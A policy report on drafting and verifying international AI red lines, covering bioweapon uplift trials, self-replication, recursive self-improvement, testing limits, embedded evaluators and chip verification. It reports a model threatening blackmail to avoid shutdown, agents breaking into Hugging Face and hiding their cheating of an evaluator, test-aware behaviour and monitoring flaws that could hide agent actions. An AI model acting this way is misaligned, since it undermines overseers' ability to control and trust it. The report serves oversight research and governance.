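Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such coaching.

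The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions may not deploy or even store the model.

The commitment outlaws having the capability without the safeguards, rather than the capability itself, and a treaty could state that as a red line. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can sign it, because it requires the safeguards as soon as the capability arrives, even if that is next year. If the capability never arrives, signatories pay for little more than tests.

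Karnofsky recommends a safety margin, with safeguards starting when test results suggest that the tripwire is near. He does so because most practical tests are easier than the real task, and a model that fails one may succeed with a different prompt, extra training or better tools. He also accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause that would free a company from its promise if a less careful rival came close to building something more capable.

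The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy has an exception of this kind: the company would not stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. This may make sense for a single company in a race, but in a treaty, the first violation would release everyone else from the rule.

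Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold in biology. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

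The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky argued for the new policy and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error. It counts against the method that one of the people who developed it now opposes using it this way. But much of the trouble came from results that did not clearly show whether the line had been crossed, and a rule can state in advance which party such results count against.

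### A testable clause on biological weapons

Taken literally, "AI must not help build biological weapons" could cover a model that explains to a schoolchild how viruses reproduce. The London experts' version is more detailed but still very broad. It would stop models from producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that "could be used" to make such weapons, which might rule out much vaccine research. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by its purpose, but no test of a model can reveal what its future users will intend. A testable clause can instead be based on whether certain people succeed at a certain task.

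If a prohibition covers models that help people cause harm, its drafters have to specify which people. The Carnegie Endowment primer, for example, describes a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A clause about novices makes sense because they far outnumber experts, but it would not cover models that help experts invent something new. Those models need a separate clause.

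Small changes in how a clause describes the people a model helps can change which models the clause covers. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old threshold without meeting the new one.

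The task is to make and release a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky doesn't specify how large the catastrophe must be. The clause below uses 10,000 deaths, though any such number is a political choice. Since nobody can run the real experiment, participants would attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people.

The trial also needs a comparison group that works without the model. If that group could use last year's AI model, each new model might add only a little, and the help that models give could grow every year without any of them crossing the line. Giving the group textbooks and a search engine but no AI model avoids this.

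For the amount of uplift, the primer suggests that a success rate above 10 percent would be a substantial chance. But if 12 percent of people would succeed with textbooks alone, the model is not to blame, so the clause should also ask how much the model adds. An outside laboratory should run the trial, because the developer profits from a favourable result. Put together, the clause might read:

> A developer may release a frontier model only after a laboratory chosen by the regulator has completed a controlled trial. Participants have a university degree but no specialist training in biology, and each has $50,000 and six months. Using harmless substitutes, they attempt the hardest steps in making and releasing a biological weapon able to kill 10,000 people. One group may use the model, while the other has the same resources but no AI model. The developer must show, with 95 percent confidence,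 either that fewer than 10 percent of such people would succeed with the model, or that the model adds less than two percentage points to their success rate. If the developer intends to publish the weights, the trial must use the model without its safeguards.

The words "the developer must show" make the rule much stricter by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose 29 people attempt the task with the model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 10 percent, the probability of 29 failures would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent. The developer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 percent. If the regulator instead had to prove with the same confidence that the rate is above 10 percent, at least seven of the 29 would have to succeed.

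Any result between one and six successes would prove neither claim, and whoever bears the burden of proof would lose. A larger trial leaves less doubt. With 46 participants, for example, the developer could still prove its claim with one success. Schwab and colleagues note that the international debate on red lines largely puts the burden of proof on developers.

Running a six-month trial on every model would be very slow. The regulator could first give each model a written test and exempt any that answers biology questions worse than a person working without AI, because such a model could hardly replace an expert adviser. Judging by Anthropic's experience, though, the exemption would probably help only developers of weaker models.

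### Unauthorised self-replication

The Beijing scientists' red line on self-replication prohibits a model from copying itself without human approval. It looks simpler to test, because whether a copy is running on somebody else's computer is a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't specify whose approval is needed. The approval of a thief who tells a stolen model to spread might therefore be enough. A better clause would require the consent of both the developer and the owner of the computers.

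The clause must also define a copy. AI agents can start more instances of the same model to split up a task, and engineers routinely back up weights. Drafters could therefore prohibit a system from moving its weights to, or starting itself on, any machine outside an approved list. An investigator could then check server records against the list. A system might still train a smaller model to imitate itself, so the drafters would have to decide whether an imitation with 90 percent of the original's ability counts as a copy.

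Regulators who want to step in before a model copies itself would have to prohibit the ability to replicate. Testers could check on an isolated network whether a model can obtain its weights, rent computing power, install itself and keep running. Researchers at Google DeepMind created a set of test tasks for self-proliferation in 2024. But a model may complete some steps and fail at others, and models have improved at such tasks gradually. Regulators would therefore have to decide how many steps are too many, which is more open to debate than whether a copy exists.

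### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. Companies disagree about when it becomes critical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its critical threshold at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy sets a separate threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

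On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the non-profit AI Safety Connect called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It asks governments to turn those limits into "a common, independently verified threshold" and to open negotiations at once.

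The groups would also give an independent authority power over systems that a company uses only internally. That power is essential here because a developer can automate its research without releasing the model that does it.

By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including the Future of Life Institute. The same day, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), urged states to press companies for immediate limits, as the UN human rights chief Volker Türk had already done. Brakel also asked states to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

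The statement contains no figure, and the companies' own limits don't easily combine into one. If governments adopted Anthropic's doubling, at least Anthropic would already be over the line by its own account. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). But a safety document dated the day before concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it.

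Zinner points out that both can be true, because one document assesses a model and the other a company's direction. A common threshold would have to specify which counts. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up could come too late, because four months at that pace would bring twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm a violation.

### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

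Some participants in the London meeting doubted that anyone could draw a non-arbitrary line. AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and their share of the work grows gradually. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. There is no obvious change at 30 or 50 percent that would justify drawing the line there.

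Many AI researchers share the doubt. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in 2025. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether red lines would help. One complained that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The sample was small and not random, but the complaint has merit.

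Some experts in London proposed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time. An inspector could look for this in the software, so the line is fairly clear. But an AI system could write the code for its successor without changing its own weights, and the ban would not cover it.

An arbitrary number can still make a good rule. Speed limits save lives even though nothing special happens to a car at 50 km/h. But traffic engineers can use decades of crash data to judge that 50 km/h is a sensible limit for a town and 150 is not, and nobody has comparable data on self-improving AI. One researcher in the interviews worried that a line set too early would hold back useful work, and that one set too late would be useless when people needed it.

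Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a less arbitrary place for the line. An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person, and Burtsev derives a similar reproduction number for AI research:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing and other bottlenecks, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

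Suppose *a* is 1.5, σ is 1 and slow human review lets only half of the gain through. R is then 0.75. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 80 percent gets through, R rises to 1.2. The model is no more capable than before, so a test of the model alone would miss the change.

This is a good reason to draw the line at 1, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. The acceleration may be invisible at first, and fast progress can also come from more compute or more staff while R stays below 1. Inspectors would need estimates of all three quantities over several development cycles, and existing evaluations don't measure how much a better AI researcher speeds up the next round of research. Companies also learn from one another, so in Burtsev's model the industry can pass 1 while every company on its own stays below it. Inspectors who applied the limit to each company separately might therefore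 never find a violator.

Bodkin and colleagues would test whether people understand the research instead of measuring how much of it is automated. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the team responsible. The team would have to explain the work without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. It would have to know the design thoroughly but would not have to explain features of AI models that nobody in the field understands. If the team failed, it would have to stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release models.

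Such an audit gives a pass or a fail, whereas automation is a matter of degree. It also makes "human approval" more meaningful, since approval means little from someone who doesn't understand what they are approving. But the result depends on the auditor's judgement, and a team could understand every step of research that is still moving dangerously fast. The audits would work better with a limit on the pace of progress than as a substitute for one.

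Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, and several preferred it to fixed lines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests what companies could track, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the work. Reporting does not prohibit anything by itself, but over a few years it could help supply the evidence needed to decide where a limit should be set.

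### Keeping a threshold up to date

Precise thresholds need frequent revision. Anthropic went through five versions of its policy in less than five months, from version 3.0 in February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Only some of these revisions changed a threshold. In April, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of its researchers, which could happen years apart.

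A broad line such as "no uncontrolled self-improvement" would have needed no revision. But nobody would know what it meant until a dispute arose, and by then each side would want the interpretation that favoured it. When a rule must be enforced against a rich company or a powerful state, vagueness is a bigger problem than becoming outdated, because drafters can plan for new technology more easily than for bad faith.

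One solution is to put the broad prohibition in the treaty and the numbers in an annex. Governments could insist on approving every change to the annex, which keeps them in control but may take years. A technical body could act faster, but companies and governments would lobby it hard. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let such a body adjust the treaty's compute limits as the technology changes. Leaving revisions to the companies is faster still, but it lets them loosen a limit just as they are about to exceed it.

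A treaty could also schedule reductions in a compute cap. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^23 in a little over three years to stay equally strict. A schedule needs no further votes, but it will be wrong if progress is faster or slower than the drafters expected. An expiry date forces a review, but the prohibition would end if the parties deadlocked. It would be safer for a stricter limit to take effect automatically until the parties agree on a new one.

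It should also be easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. For example, the technical body might be able to tighten one by a simple majority but need the consent of governments to loosen it. Loosening must still be possible, because early fears can be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. A permanent red line at GPT-2's level would have outlawed almost every language model since.

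## Can tests show that an AI system is on the safe side of a line?

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network once, it has that ability, even if later attempts fail. But a developer who wants to show that a model respects a red line usually has to prove that the model lacks an ability. This is much harder, because testers can only report that they looked for the ability and didn't find it.

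### What a clean record proves

If testers give a model 1,000 chances to break a rule and it never does, the true violation rate could still be 0.3 percent, because at that rate the probability of 1,000 clean trials is 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean about 3,000 violations in a million uses. Dividing three by the number of clean trials closely approximates this limit.

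| Independent trials without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Running three million trials may be feasible when a computer can ask and grade each question in seconds, but not when each trial takes a day of work or a laboratory. Even a rate of one violation per million requests would mean 100 violations a day for a service that handles 100 million requests a day. That number might be tolerable if the violations were rude replies, but not if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

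The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and one who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards can reuse and share it. The limits in the table are therefore optimistic for any rule that people will deliberately try to break.

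Even a positive result needs careful reading when a test measures a model's tendencies. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was planning to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. The UK's AI Security Institute complained that many tests of this kind lacked control conditions and that people often exaggerated the results. The experiment shows that the model could resort to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

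### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

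For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success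 rate, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A developer could not have used these results to satisfy the sample clause on biological weapons. The clause requires a success rate below 10 percent, but four successes among 77 people are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 11.5 percent. The clause's alternative limit is an increase of two percentage points, and the difference between the groups is compatible with AI adding almost five. A trial that finds no significant effect can therefore still fail to show that a model is below the limit.

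The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Two more came out during the eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which might suggest that the main obstacle was manual skill that text can't convey. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so at least part of what held the novices back in 2025 may be disappearing.

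Comparing two generations of models can show when an old test result is out of date. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit evaluator, which randomly gave participants an older or a newer Claude model and eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older one achieved in eight. The task was programming, so the figure doesn't carry over to biology, but a regulator could use a short trial like this to decide when to repeat a long one.

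### Why tests miss things

Tests may understate what a model can do if testers don't use it well. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. A patient attacker with better tools could get more from the same model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software that testers connect to a model. It also notes that AI agents are often less reliable at real tasks than their benchmark scores suggest, so a test can also overstate a danger.

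Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model follows the rules only when it recognises a test, even a thousand clean trials reveal very little, because they all share the same flaw. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, is more positive and told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

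One response is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal computations as well as its answers. They could then search for signs that it has recognised a test, or alter the computations to suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Testers used such a technique on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Companies have rarely given outsiders the access this requires, and nobody yet knows how to read everything that happens inside a large model.

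A third problem is that the system may change after the test. A developer can connect a released model to new tools, and anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. It also reports that several developers' own evaluations can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. If this is right, anyone may soon be able to download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

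### What the UN panel concluded about loss of control

Testing shortly before release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in training and evaluation at OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly's panel of 40 scientists, examined the case in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the brief's summary, the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

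The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as the inability of humans to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal they didn't intend, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and runs in an environment that doesn't stop it. All three conditions were present at OpenAI. Testing a model may reveal something about its goals and capabilities, but its environment depends on how the company runs its networks. A model could pass every test in one company's secure laboratory and still be dangerous in another's.

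The brief explains why a good test result for one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor. Ordinary mistakes become rarer as a system improves, but a system with a bad goal gets better at pursuing it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. It also quotes panel member Qinghua Lu, who called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The brief makes no recommendations and doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It also doesn't treat the end of this incident as a guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

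### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have so far tested models over the internet shortly before release, often in a hurry. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' biology skills, had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra model. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

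An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point to similar on-site assessments in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first embedded assessment at a frontier AI developer took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

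More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions for this work:

- The evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and their payment doesn't depend on what they find.
- The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree publicly.
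- Evaluators can publish their methods and findings, with limited redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
- They have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Companies have met these conditions only in part. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

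OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research review its monitoring system in July and August. They found flaws that could have hidden many agent actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

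In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which will send six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

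Some obstacles would remain even if companies were more generous. Companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware that would let evaluators analyse a model's internal signals without seeing its weights. The field also has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the necessary expertise often have ties to the companies. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Mandatory access would reduce that pressure, because a company could no longer shut out a critical evaluator.

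### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, so gaps in the evidence count against the developer. OpenAI has adopted safety cases for its own decisions, and a regulator could require one before training, internal use or release.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what such a case should establish about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The developer would have to show that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any subversive reasoning. Embedded evaluators would then try to verify or disprove each claim.

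The claim about detection is the most important, because the evidence for the others depends on it. Clean test results are weak evidence if a model could have concealed its reasoning. So is a log that shows no attempts at subversion, if agents could have kept their actions out of it. METR and Redwood found this kind of logging flaw at OpenAI.

A safety case is limited by what existing methods can establish. If no method can establish that a model would never undermine its controls, an honest developer can't claim this, and a strict regulator would have to refuse permission until the science improved. Refusal may be right for the most serious dangers, but a regulator would be under great pressure to accept a weak argument for a model that had cost billions to build. The developer would also know far more about the model than the regulator, which is another reason to let independent evaluators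 see the evidence behind the argument.

### Monitoring after release

Real use provides far more evidence than any test. A developer could first release a model to a limited group and monitor its use. If the monitors found no violations in 300,000 conversations, the rate for similar users would plausibly be below one in 100,000. But that assumes the monitors catch every violation. If they catch only half, that upper limit doubles to one in 50,000.

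Monitoring can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, and developers can share what they learn. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for shared incident reports. But monitoring reduces users' privacy, since a person or program has to examine what they do.

Monitoring works best when the first violation does limited damage and the developer can still withdraw the model. Neither condition holds if somebody uses a downloaded model to make a biological weapon. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see how people use the model, restore safeguards that they remove or recall the copies. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends testing open-weight models before release to see what they could do if someone deliberately retrained them to cause harm. Developers can't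 correct a mistake in those tests after release, so they would need stronger proof beforehand than for a model that stays on their own servers.

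## How could one country check that another is complying?

A government can order a company on its own territory to admit evaluators, but not a developer in a rival country. The rival government might also help the developer hide a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an opponent that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

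*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the problem into four questions. Has the other country described its uses of AI chips truthfully? Do those uses comply with the rules? Is it also using those chips for anything it hasn't declared? Does it have other chips it hasn't declared? A country that cheats will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. The questions focus on chips because chips take up space and use electricity, which makes them harder to hide than data or algorithms that anyone can copy in secret.

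### What a training run leaves behind

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the level at which California's law starts to regulate frontier models. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips a developer needs to finish in 100 days is therefore:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

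The chips would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each. They would draw about 29 megawatts day and night, nearly all of which would turn into heat. A government that wanted to hide the run would have to conceal the purchase, power supply, cooling equipment and staff.

Satellites could probably find a large data centre if nobody tried to disguise it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Facilities of that size need large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. The estimate comes from a single study. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than that program.

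A developer could stay under 10 megawatts by spreading the same training run over a year, which would take only about 7,900 chips. The developer could also divide 29,000 chips among 29 sites, each with cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a large supermarket. Training across many sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), advise planning for it to work with little loss of efficiency.

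Better algorithms make hiding easier every year. The table below assumes that they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, and that the developer still uses H100s for 100 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 7 MW | Perhaps a cooling tower |
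| 5 | 3 × 10^24 | 900 | 0.9 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 8 | 4 × 10^23 | 110 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container |

A treaty could lower its cap each year to keep up with technical progress, but inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. The draft treaty on superintelligence already has this problem, because 290 chips could reach its cap of 10^24 operations in 100 days. It would therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

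Data centres of any size are harder to find when a country deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records help only a little, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and several hundred ordinary data centres also draw more than 10 megawatts around the clock.

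### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces nearly all of them, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every new chip before it is sent to a data centre.

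A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and owners would update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to check that nobody removed any between visits.

A chip could also report its location. Servers at known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere.

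*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which the seller asks a customer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A customer who has smuggled chips abroad will struggle to comply. The method is new, but the United States could try it when enforcing its export controls. Any lessons would be useful for a later treaty.

Tracking new chips would not account for the ones that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of these may belong to small firms that nobody has listed, but a million chips would be enough for more than thirty simultaneous runs like the one in the example. A treaty would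 therefore be most vulnerable at the start, before inspectors had found the existing chips.

### Accounting for every hour

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Training a prohibited model and answering customers' questions use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors can try to show that permitted work left the chips no capacity for anything else, a method called compute accounting.

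Inspectors would have to account for computing time very precisely in a country with many chips. The example run takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. A country with a million declared chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and the run would use only 0.8 percent of them. Inspectors who accounted for 99 percent of the country's computing time would still leave enough unaccounted for to complete the run. A violator would have to gather that time into usable blocks, which makes cheating harder than it appears from these totals, but a small accounting error could still hide a large run.

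The accounts may also fail to balance for an innocent reason, since chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector would have to work out whether the extra operations were repetition or a second, secret run.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer keeps a log with the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors pick a random stretch, redo the training from one snapshot and check whether the result closely matches the next. If 1 percent of the stretches were false, redoing 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. However, a clever developer may be able to invent a log that passes,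 and researchers are still working on tests that would catch this.

Sensors can provide a second check. An inspector could first read the code while the chips do approved work and measure how much power they draw, then return only if the pattern changes. If no one read the code first, a developer could probably disguise training as ordinary use by running the training about 20 percent more slowly.

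Another method physically prevents large training runs. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text, so each group can still answer written questions, but they can't carry the model updates that thousands of chips constantly exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never have to see the code. However, it would slow down services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections would defeat it.

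### Checking a computation without seeing it

To redo a training run, inspectors would have to handle the model's weights and code, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Much of the research on verification is therefore about checking a computation without letting the inspectors see it.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, could help. Both countries encrypt their data, and the chip unlocks it only for a program that both have examined in advance. The program might test one country's model with the other's secret questions and report only "pass" or "fail". Neither side sees the other's data, and a digital signature shows that the approved program produced the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

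Harack and colleagues propose two ways to extend the idea to entire data centres. Both use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of some data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. The check would proceed as follows:

1. While a data centre works, it produces fingerprints of the code, models and data it uses.
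2. Its owner later takes the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there make new fingerprints and compare them with the old ones, to show that these are the same files.
4. The inspectors' tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

In one proposal, the AI chips make the fingerprints themselves through confidential computing, while in the other, separate devices on the network cables make them by recording everything that passes through.

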